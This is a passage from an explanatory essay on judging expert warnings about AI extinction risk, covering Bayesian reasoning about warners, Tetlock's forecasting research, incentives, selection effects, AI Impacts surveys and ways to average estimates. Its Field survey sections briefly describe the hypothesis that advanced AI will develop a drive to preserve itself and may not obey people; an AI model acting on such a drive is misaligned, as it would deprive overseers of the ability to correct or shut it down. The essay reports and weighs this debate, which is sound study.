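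Silence is also evidence. If the insider in the first example says nothing, the ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.7, and the listener's 1 per cent falls to about 0.6. But newspapers don't report silences. Suppose an industry has 1,000 insiders, each with a 3 per cent chance of warning if the danger is real and a 1 per cent chance if it isn't. A reader who picked one of them in advance and then heard that person warn would have evidence with a ratio of 3. A reader who hears only that "an AI insider" has spoken out learns almost nothing, because among so many people at least one was nearly certain to do so either way. Knowing how many had spoken out would be much more useful, since the reader should expect about thirty if the danger is real and about ten if it isn't.

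### Twenty warners or one

As with the expert and the devoted follower, counting warners works only if they made up their minds separately. The table shows how much difference this makes when twenty insiders like the one in the first example warn a listener who starts at 1 per cent.

| What the listener learns | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One insider warns | 2 | 2% |
| All twenty warn, repeating a single source | 2 | 2% |
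| Twenty judge separately; twelve warn and eight stay silent | about 47 | 32% |
| Twenty judge separately and all warn | about 1 million | 99.99% |

Twelve warnings from people who reached their conclusions independently are much better evidence than twenty from people who had the same teacher and accepted the same argument.

Unanimity should make a listener a little suspicious. If each of the twenty judges separately and warns with probability 0.6 when the danger is real, all of them will warn only about once in 27,000 such cases. Unanimity is much more likely if they copy one another. If the listener thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the whole group took its view from one source, the ratio for twenty unanimous warnings falls from a million to about 2.

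No real group matches either extreme. People who share a teacher can still check what the teacher told them, and some will reject it. But people who warn about AI do share a good deal. Prospect points out that the warnings of 2026 contained little that was new, since Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and others had voiced similar fears for years. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, wanted to know what impression people form just from working with the most advanced models. People in the industry may already have absorbed the worries of the AI safety community, the researchers and campaigners who work on preventing such disasters, so he found this hard to establish, but he didn't think it was impossible. One could ask researchers when they began to worry and why. Someone who began to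 worry because of a test result in their own laboratory adds more evidence than someone who joined the laboratory because they had read Bostrom as a student.

People who reassure us may also have copied one another. If ten executives say that AI is only a tool, and all of them got the phrase from the same conferences, their statements together provide roughly as much evidence as one executive's.

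### What Tetlock found about fame

The best-known evidence on fame comes from Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting, described in *Expert political judgment*, first published in 2005. For about twenty years he collected predictions from 284 experts, who averaged more than twelve years of experience in their specialities. He asked for probabilities so that he could score the answers. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions, on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) counts 82,361 probability estimates, probably because experts usually rated three possible outcomes for each question.

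The experts Tetlock studied were generally too sure of themselves. He told Shrink Rap Radio that when they were 90 per cent confident of something, it happened about 70 per cent of the time, and when they were 70 per cent confident, about half the time. Menand writes in *Everybody's an Expert* that Tetlock found experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues "far from the limelight".

Journalists have often made this result sound stronger than it is. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) called fame the only consistent difference between better and worse experts. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes Menand as reporting that the better known forecasters are, the less reliable their guesses. But Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, says the one thing that separated good forecasters from bad ones was their style of thinking, which fits Tetlock's numbers better.

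Tetlock took his names for the two thinking styles from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big theory to everything, while foxes draw on many small ideas, qualify what they say and concede points to opponents. Experts who weighed both sides in this way were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). Correlations run from −1 to 1, and squaring one gives the share of the variation that two things have in common, so thinking style accounts for about 8 per cent of the differences in prominence. If style were the only link between fame and overconfidence, their correlation would be only about 0.1. The real figure may be higher, because the two may also be linked in other ways. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, reports that the correlation is positive but not how large it is.

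Tetlock thinks fame and overconfidence each contribute to the other. Overconfident experts are more quotable, and they may also be keener to appear on television. That is a reason to discount a famous person's stated confidence somewhat, but not to believe the opposite of what they say or assume that an unknown person is right.

Tetlock's results for extreme forecasts are more dramatic. *The Problem with Punditry* describes ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005 by people he calls boomsters and doomsters. Boomsters gave an average probability of 65 per cent to rosy outcomes, such as the Dow Jones index reaching 36,000, and 15 per cent of these came true. Doomsters gave an average of 70 per cent to bleak outcomes, such as the break-up of Canada or Nigeria, and 12 per cent came true.

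It would be a mistake to apply the same discount to AI and divide every p(doom) by six, because giving extinction a 10 per cent chance is a different kind of claim from giving Canada's breakup a 70 per cent chance. These figures also don't show whether the doomsters knew anything. If only 3 per cent of comparable countries broke up when no doomster had predicted it, a rate of 12 per cent would mean that the doomsters had noticed something real but badly exaggerated it. The boomsters did almost as badly, so anyone who cites Tetlock against people who predict disaster should be nearly as suspicious of people who predict abundance.

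The study has two other limits as evidence about AI. The economist Bryan Caplan objects in Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock left out questions the experts would have found too easy, which made them look worse than they are. This is a good defence of experts in general, but whether AI will kill everyone is a hard and controversial question, so the study's focus on hard questions makes it more relevant here. The second limit supports the warners. Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs would be overrepresented among the experts who made the most spectacularly far-sighted predictions, although they do worse on average. A listener who ignores all hedgehogs will be right more often, but may miss a rare disaster that only a hedgehog predicted.

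### Two famous men and some engineers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was completely obvious that AI would do their job better within five years. He added that it might take ten, and those ten years are nearly over. Computers have become very good at some parts of reading scans, but hospitals still want more radiologists than they can find. In 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400, up 55 per cent since Hinton spoke. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to order and take responsibility for the result.

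Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He deserves credit for admitting the error. But "right, only too early" is also one of seven excuses, listed by LeCompte from Tetlock's book, that experts used to protect their reputations. When their forecasts failed, hedgehogs changed their views by only 19 per cent of the amount required by the rules of probability, and foxes by 59 per cent.

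Hinton's radiology forecast was broadly right that neural networks would learn to read images, and he had been right about neural networks for decades when few people in the field agreed. He misjudged how that ability would change radiology in practice, which also depended on hospital routines, law and the parts of the job that outsiders don't see. A forecast that AI will cause human extinction also depends heavily on how capable systems come to affect the world. The episode is therefore a reason to give more weight to what Hinton says about how AI systems learn than to his dates for what they will do to society.

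In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich made a much grimmer prediction, that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed people in that decade, including in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but not on that scale, and the world's death rate fell. New varieties of wheat and rice had begun to raise harvests. In 2009 Ehrlich wrote that the book's most serious flaw may have been that it was too optimistic about the future. He was a frequent guest on American television and stayed famous after the 1970s, which fits Tetlock's complaint that people who overclaim rarely suffer for it.

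The engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* had hardly any public influence. Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a philosopher's essay on how people discuss AI risk, retells their story. Roger Boisjoly worked for Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals, or O-rings, in the shuttle's booster rockets. Six months before the launch, he wrote to managers that the seals could fail and cause a catastrophe with "loss of human life". The night before the launch, with freezing weather on the way, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but they overruled their engineers after a NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" The shuttle exploded on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died.

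The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 launches, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman asked after the accident, so hindsight may have affected the engineers' answers. But the programme's full record, two shuttles lost in 135 flights, favours the engineers' estimate. The chance of losing at least two was about 39 per cent if the engineers were right and about one in a million if the managers were.

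That evidence came too late for *Challenger*. Before its last flight, the shuttles had completed 24 missions without a death, and managers could point to this record. But even if each launch had a 1 in 100 risk of disaster, there was a 79 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the record hardly counted against the engineers. The same caution applies to the argument that AI hasn't killed us yet.

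These cases illustrate that fame can be a poor guide to accuracy, but they don't prove that it usually is, because it is easy to pick cases where a famous person was right. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and he was right. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had explained the chain reaction to Einstein only weeks before, did most of the drafting and wanted a signature that Roosevelt would notice. Most of the letter's credibility came from Szilard, though Einstein's signature gave it more influence. We also don't tell stories about the many obscure engineers who must have predicted disasters that never happened.

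Price himself mentions an important difference between *Challenger* and AI. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system they expected to fail, but nobody has designed a superintelligent AI. The people who warn about it therefore can't know it as well as Boisjoly knew his seals.

### Does the messenger change what the public believes?

If fame gives a warning more influence than it deserves, the same words should persuade more people when they come from someone famous. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same warning and varying only the name attached to it. Several recent experiments on attitudes to AI come close to this design, but they varied the text, either along with the name or instead of it.

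*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned each AI expert one of several texts, by writers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The texts make different arguments, so if one changed more minds than another, that wouldn't show whether the author or the argument was responsible.

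*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments, in which the researchers fixed their analysis in advance. People who read that scientists agreed about benefits became more supportive of AI intended for socially good purposes. A warning might work differently. But if agreement also persuades people about danger, they may be treating twenty scientists as twenty independent sources without asking where the scientists got their views.

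*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* used a national panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025 and found that they viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that the difference came mainly from doubts about prudence, especially a belief that AI science was having unintended consequences. These views didn't improve significantly between 2024 and 2025. It isn't obvious how they affect the way people receive a warning, because someone who considers AI scientists reckless may distrust everything they say, or may readily believe one who says that the others are reckless.

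The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) asked Americans who should determine how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked above the technology companies that build it. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it had an interest in this answer. The result also doesn't show that people distrust what the companies say, because someone could believe everything a company said about the technology and still not want it to decide.

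Even an experiment that varied only the name would measure clout, not whether people were right to believe Hinton over an unknown researcher.

### Who gains from a warning, and who gains from reassurance

Some critics think the AI industry benefits from talk of extinction. Prospect argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand, and that predictions of doom and of wonders both advertise the technology's power. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender complains about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news, where reporters too readily believe industry insiders on either side and ignore outside critics or treat them as the token sceptics. Price quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which said that the spectre of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms attract investment and weakens the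 case for regulation.

Werd I/O's *Experts don't trust tech CEOs on AI, survey shows* quotes the suspicion that the leading companies support regulation because smaller rivals would find it harder to comply. On this view frightening talk helps firms get rules, whereas *Nature*'s account is that it helps them avoid rules. Both could be true, because a company may want a licensing system for its competitors and no liability for itself. But if critics can attribute a company's warnings to its interests whichever policy it favours, they need separate evidence that those interests are the reason for the warnings. Internal emails would help, as would a record of the company lobbying against rules it called for in public.

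Suppose a company would issue a warning with probability 0.8 if the danger were real, and with probability 0.7 if it were not, because warnings are good for business. The ratio is about 1.14, so a listener who put the chance of danger at 1 per cent before the warning should raise it to about 1.1 per cent. This heavy discount seems to me about right for statements from a company's press office, but it doesn't apply to everyone who gives the same warning. An academic who warns about AI has no shares to promote, though a warning may still bring grants, invitations and book sales.

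*Nature* also accused the scientists of a "sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Whatever the scientists' intentions, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether stories about existential risk distract people from immediate dangers such as biased systems. Neuroscience News describes their three preregistered online experiments, which had 10,800 participants. AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that even people who had read apocalyptic warnings remained concerned about present dangers. That counts against the accusation, at least for individual readers. Politicians and journalists don't have time to address every threat, so the warnings could still distract them.

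Dismissing warnings is just as profitable as issuing them. Jensen Huang's company sells chips to AI developers, who would buy fewer if governments slowed them down. Suppose the head of such a company would be 95 per cent likely to tell the public there was nothing to fear if that were true, and 90 per cent likely if it were false. A listener who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of serious danger should lower that to about 9.5 per cent on hearing the reassurance. By the same reasoning, if the head of a chipmaker asked governments to restrict all its chip sales, including those to its best customers, people should take the request very seriously.

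For novel risks, Price advises decision-makers to listen to experts as far as they can identify them, to expect unwelcome news from them, and to remember that people whose interests the news threatens have a reason to attack the messenger. He would ignore attacks on the character of the person giving the warning unless they bear on whether the warning is credible. The schedule pressure on NASA's managers was not evidence about whether the seals would hold.

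### Which people and which arguments get heard

Someone who warns about AI can be honest, have no financial interest and still belong to a group whose estimates are too high. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest how this could happen. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably think it might go terribly wrong. In the smaller AI safety community, they say, stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause.

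Selection can have a large effect on a field's opinions even if nobody changes their mind. Imagine 1,000 students who hear the case for worrying about AI. A hundred find it convincing and put the risk of extinction at 20 per cent, while the other 900 put it at 0.1 per cent. Half of the worried students go on to work on AI safety, but only one in a hundred of the rest do, so 50 of the field's 59 people say 20 per cent. A survey of the field would show a median of 20 per cent, although the median among all 1,000 students was 0.1 per cent.

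Averaging many estimates doesn't remove a bias that all the forecasters share. If every estimate is five times too high, so is the average. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that if election forecasters all leaned towards the party in power, a few elections would reveal the bias, but that forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way.

They also suspect that forecasters lean towards worry, since the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism and people with a high p(doom) may be more inclined to take up forecasting. They may be right, but the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were much less worried than the AI experts, so either this selection was weak among them or an unselected group would have been even less worried. Selection also works in the other direction, because someone who is convinced that advanced AI will kill everyone may refuse to help build it, which leaves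 the companies with less worried staff.

Sempere applies the idea of selection to arguments. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous, he writes, and no community has put the same effort into the case against. A member of his forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics, where full-time apologists far outnumber full-time opponents, so a fair-minded visitor will find that the apologists have an answer to every common objection and may conclude that they have won the argument. Someone who hears the argument about AI and puts the risk at one in a million usually won't spend a career refuting it, but will "bounce off" and do something else. If these people include neuroscientists, machine-learning engineers and policy specialists, the best objections may never get written down.

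Sempere also describes how this can mislead people who argue in good faith. Each newcomer has their own reason for doubting the danger, and someone who has studied the subject for years can answer it. The newcomers come to agree one by one, but nobody ever weighs all their doubts together against the case for worry.

Sempere also suspects that social pressure plays a part. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI safety community lives, often become more worried about AI, and he takes this as a sign that something besides evidence is persuading them. He was involved with a summer camp that isolated young people from their ordinary lives, and he thinks isolation makes people easier to convince of any unusual idea, true or false. He admits that this is personal experience and may not generalise. People in the Bay Area also see new AI systems earlier and meet those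 who build them, which could explain their greater worry without social pressure.

None of this shows that the warnings are wrong. The person who made the comparison with apologists pointed out that defenders of evolution also built up a large stock of answers to creationists, and evolution is true. A one-sided supply of arguments is only a reason for people who find the debate lopsided to trust that impression less. The supply has also become less one-sided, partly because Narayanan and Kapoor have spent several years developing the sceptical case. And Sempere, after listing his doubts, still put the chance of doom at about 10 per cent. He was objecting to people who put it at 80 per cent or more, and he thought the difference didn't matter much in practice.

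Selection also affects who reassures us about AI. A company is unlikely to promote someone to chief executive who thinks its main product should not exist. Investors who expect AI to end badly may stay out of the industry, leaving the optimists. An economist who has never taken the idea of superintelligence seriously may "bounce off" the case for worry, as Sempere's engineers did, without having found an error in it.

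### What a sacrifice proves

Warnings are easy to make, so people take more notice when the person making one gives something up. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, but Kokotajlo did not know that when he refused.

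Resigning at great personal sacrifice is strong evidence that an insider means what they say. How much it adds to the evidence for the danger depends on how often insiders are right. Suppose an insider comes to believe in the danger with probability 0.6 if it is real and 0.3 if it isn't. Everyone who believes in it issues a warning, and so do half of those who don't, for attention or business reasons. The probability that an insider warns is then 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.65 if it isn't, so a warning is only about 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real. Now suppose that one believer in ten resigns at great personal sacrifice and that no unbeliever would. The probabilities of such a resignation are 0.06 and 0.03, so it is twice as likely if the danger is real.

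The sacrifice makes the warning more informative by ruling out insincere people. But a bigger sacrifice can't raise the ratio above 2, because sincere insiders are only twice as likely to hold this belief when it is true as when it is false. The one exception would be if people who feel strongly enough to give up a fortune also judge the danger better, and there is no obvious reason they should.

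Many people have made sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. In 1844 thousands of Americans followed the preacher William Miller in expecting Christ to return on 22 October, and some farmers left their crops in the fields. Those farmers were clearly sincere. Boisjoly was sincere too, and he was right, but the reason to believe him was what he knew about seals in cold weather.

Resigning can also be less of a sacrifice than it looks. A rich employee may hardly notice the loss of some shares, and a person who leaves with a warning may get a book contract, a job at a campaign group or a great deal of admiration. When a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, people had good reason to ask what he had given up when judging whether he meant it, but they had to ask what he had seen to judge whether he was right.

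Most people who offer reassurance about AI give up nothing by doing so, and many benefit from it. Someone who had built a career on the dangers of AI, however, would risk losing friends and funding by announcing that they had exaggerated those dangers. Listeners should take such a person's sincerity as seriously as Kokotajlo's, and then ask what changed their mind.

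## How to read disagreement among experts

AI researchers sincerely hold very different views about how dangerous AI is. In a December 2024 survey, a quarter of them put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the political writer Richard Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with such numbers. He thinks people can usually trust experts who agree, but that these experts can't agree on anything.

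### Field's 111 experts

Field emailed 1,090 people to find out why experts disagree, and 111 responded (about 10 per cent). Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey.

The respondents' beliefs tended to cluster around two views of AI. One is that AI is a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves. The other is that advanced AI is more like an agent and will develop a drive to preserve itself. But many respondents didn't fit neatly into either camp. About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

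Field also asked how well people knew basic ideas in AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Field suggests some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research.

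That correlation accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation, and the safety researchers alone could produce most of it. Field's percentages for people's jobs are consistent with 86 people having answered, eight of them safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship. The safety researchers agreed less than other people that the risks are overstated, by an average of about 1.7 points on a five-point scale. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across the sample, those eight people would produce a correlation of nearly −0.2 even with no connection between familiarity and concern among everyone else.

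Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to learn them. Field's respondents barely changed their views after reading a short passage about AI, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test. His survey is useful for showing which beliefs go together, but not for estimating how many AI experts hold them.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, can better estimate how common the worry is. In September 2026 it published its latest results, based on answers it collected in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent responded, and 1,580 people remained after the group removed those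 it had invited by mistake.

In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

The median had doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10, while the mean had risen much less sharply from 16.2 per cent. People tend to choose round numbers, so the median can jump from one to the next when a few people change their answers. Here, it moved because the share of researchers who gave at least 10 per cent rose from roughly 40 per cent to 51. Different people also answered each time.

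The wording of the question also matters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls that when the 2023 results came out, headlines announced that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The researchers had given that figure for either extinction or disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but that there is some evidence it is a small part.

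"Catastrophe" can mean something milder still. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed, but because the threshold was so low, we can learn little about extinction from their estimates.

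### Who didn't answer

Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited didn't reply, and they may have been less worried than those who did. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered this possibility in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion of the 2023 results. In his example, researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more are three times as likely to answer as everyone else, so if they make up 40 per cent of respondents, they are only about 20 per cent of all researchers. On the same assumption, the share who put the risk that high in the latest survey would fall from 51 per cent to about 26 per cent, and the median risk estimate would drop to between 1 and 10 per cent.

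Grace doubts that the bias is nearly that large. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Her best evidence comes from researchers who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 per cent, so people with a special interest in AI risk can't explain that figure.

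People who had barely considered the subject gave much the same answer as people who had studied it. This answers the accusation that safety enthusiasts filled in the survey, but it also raises a doubt about what kind of expertise the survey measures. The checks on who responded date from 2023, when the response rate was 15 per cent. The latest survey had a lower rate, which leaves more room for bias.

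The surveys may be biased in other ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts sample because their employers now publish less. The respondents also answered before the incidents of 2026.

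Selection can have large effects when people choose whether to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 per cent before it began, on a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. AI Impacts chose whom to invite, so its sample is much better than a lecture audience. Its result is reasonable evidence that many researchers who publish at the main conferences take the danger seriously, but weak evidence that the typical one would say 10 per cent rather than 3.

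### Are the numbers empty?

Some people conclude from the spread that the estimates mean nothing. If the estimates do carry information, researchers should give similar answers to questions that ask for nearly the same thing, and their answers should fit with their other beliefs about AI.

Experts' answers about dates are badly inconsistent. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50 per cent chance by 2042. Asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave a date of 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the dates are 56 years apart, and Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey can't fully explain why.

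The answers about extinction are steadier. In 2023 AI Impacts asked four differently worded questions, and the median answer to each was 5 or 10 per cent. Field's results also show that people's estimates of danger are consistent with their beliefs about what AI is. We can therefore learn something from a person's p(doom) about how they think AI works, but not whether they are right, since consistent beliefs can still be false.

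A wide spread in expert estimates doesn't prove much by itself. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30 per cent. That question has a definite answer, and the forecasts aren't uninformative just because they differ. Some of the spread in extinction estimates may reflect different expectations about governments rather than about AI. A reader of Hanania's article suspected that some optimists expect governments to ban or restrict the technology.

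Grace doesn't think the survey numbers are reliable forecasts, but she argues that they show some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. People used to say that none were, which would have been a good reason for everyone else to relax. The surveys would show that to be false even if every figure in them were several times too high.

### An immature field

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the disagreement is itself a bad sign. In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to their book, they point to the three computer scientists who shared the Turing Award for the work behind modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger. They argue that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine will behave.

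If AI were a mature field, we would expect its leading scientists to agree on what their systems can be made to do, as engineers mostly agree about how much weight a bridge can bear. They don't, which fits an immature field. But experts in mature fields also disagree about forecasts. Economists understand inflation much better than they did a century ago, and still give different predictions for next year. Estimates of extinction risk from AI depend on what companies and governments will do, so even a complete theory of neural networks would leave some disagreement.

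Showing that a field's immaturity makes it dangerous is harder. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that immaturity usually makes a technology safer. When physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is different because companies can "grow" increasingly capable systems without understanding them. They compare this to physicists setting off larger and larger explosions while still arguing about how explosions work.

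In that comparison, the growing explosions are the alarming part. They would be just as alarming if all the physicists had agreed, on equally little evidence, that nothing would go wrong. Experts in an immature field with harmless products would probably disagree too. Disagreement is therefore evidence that researchers don't understand their systems well, but it barely affects the odds that those systems will kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this, since they say disagreement doesn't establish their book's thesis.

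They also claim that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have seen a substantial risk of global catastrophe in thermonuclear war. That is a judgement about what people might do with a weapon. A closer comparison is the worry in 1942 that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists could calculate whether it would, and the results persuaded most of them that it wouldn't. AI researchers have no similar calculation that could settle their dispute.

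### Different views of history

The disagreement may have little to do with computer science. Fisher and Severini trace it to beliefs about history and technology. They identify three questions that divide sceptics from people who expect AGI to transform society: whether intelligence needs a biological brain, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what path technological progress usually takes.

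The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, accepts that any single technology improves quickly for a while and then levels off. But he thinks another technology always takes over and improves faster, so overall progress keeps accelerating. If language models stopped improving tomorrow, someone who shared his view would wait for the next method, while a sceptic would see the end of another boom. Extrapolations like Kurzweil's are older than computers. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams concluded from the growth of coal extraction that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

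Fisher and Severini report that Hinton attributes the disagreement between optimists and pessimists to differences in disposition and mood, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

If the disagreement were mainly technical, new technical evidence and long discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute brought worried and sceptical forecasters together for dozens of hours, and their views hardly changed, which supports Fisher and Severini. But evidence has changed some minds, which a fixed philosophy of history wouldn't explain. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task better than people moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT, and then to 2042.

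Their account also leaves part of the dispute unexplained, because it covers whether AGI will transform society but not whether it will do harm. People who expect AGI to transform society can still disagree about whether it will obey us. In Field's survey, the disagreement about obedience was partly about whether advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves. Researchers can at least look for early signs of such a drive in existing systems, so the disagreement isn't only a matter of temperament.

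### Two ways to average

Someone who wants a single figure from experts who disagree has to choose how to combine their estimates. In the 2022 tournament, for example, AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. The obvious method, the arithmetic mean, gives 1.69 per cent.

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 3 per cent becomes about 0.0309 and 0.38 per cent about 0.0038. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.0109. Dividing this by one plus itself converts it back to a probability of about 1.07 per cent.

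Here the two methods give fairly similar results. They diverge when the experts are further apart, as the table shows.

| Two experts' estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 0.38% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 12% and 0.01% | 6% | 0.37% |
| 24% and 0.01% | 12% | 0.56% |
| 12% and 0.001% | 6% | 0.12% |

If two experts give estimates of 12 and 0.01 per cent, changing the method of averaging them changes the answer by a factor of 16. If the worried expert doubles their estimate to 24 per cent, the answer at most doubles. If the calm expert divides theirs by ten, the arithmetic mean barely changes and the geometric mean falls by about two-thirds. Whoever picks the method can therefore affect the result more than either expert can.

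The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts is basically right about AI and nobody can tell which. If one expert puts the risk at 12 per cent, another puts it at 0.01 per cent, and each is equally likely to be right, the overall risk is about 6 per cent. An even lower estimate from the second expert would barely reduce that figure, because there would still be a one in two chance that the first is right.

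The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if the experts are like imperfect instruments measuring the same thing, each of which may be wrong by some factor in either direction. It also gives the same result whether we combine the estimates before or after the experts update on new evidence. Evidence that is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't multiplies each expert's odds by four, and so multiplies their geometric mean by four. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. Starting from estimates of 12 and 0.01 per cent, the same evidence gives 20.4 per cent if we average first and 17.7 per cent if the experts update first.

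But the geometric mean has a serious weakness when a disaster could happen in several ways. Suppose one expert gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction through an engineered virus and 0.1 per cent through a war fought by machines, and another reverses the figures. If the two routes can't both happen, each expert puts the total risk at 10.1 per cent, so any sensible average should too. If we take the geometric mean for each route and add the results, we get only about 2.1 per cent. The arithmetic mean gives 10.1 per cent whether we average the routes separately or the totals. The geometric mean also falls to zero if a single expert says "zero", whatever the others say.

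For extinction by AI, the arithmetic mean is the more defensible choice, because the experts seem to hold different views of what AI is, rather than erring at random as instruments do. But using the mean requires a judgement about how likely each view is to be right, and equal weights are only one choice. Someone who gives the worried expert a one in ten chance of being right should estimate about 1.2 per cent, instead of the 6 per cent that equal weights give.

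Surveys of many people involve similar choices. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning AI Impacts' answers about dates into a single curve requires several judgement calls. For extinction, if three people gave the survey's quartiles of 1, 10 and 25 per cent as their estimates, the mean would be 12 per cent and the median 10 per cent, while the geometric mean of their odds would correspond to a probability of about 6.7 per cent. A newspaper could honestly report any of these as the average expert's view.

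### Deferring to experts or judging for oneself

Once readers have a figure for the experts, they still have to decide how much it should change their own. Yudkowsky and Soares tell them to compare the arguments on both sides and judge for themselves. This is good advice in one respect, because readers can't settle a question by trusting experts who disagree. It is also the advice we would expect from people confident in their arguments. A reader who has just finished their book has heard one side at length and, like Goldman's novice, can't check most specialist claims.

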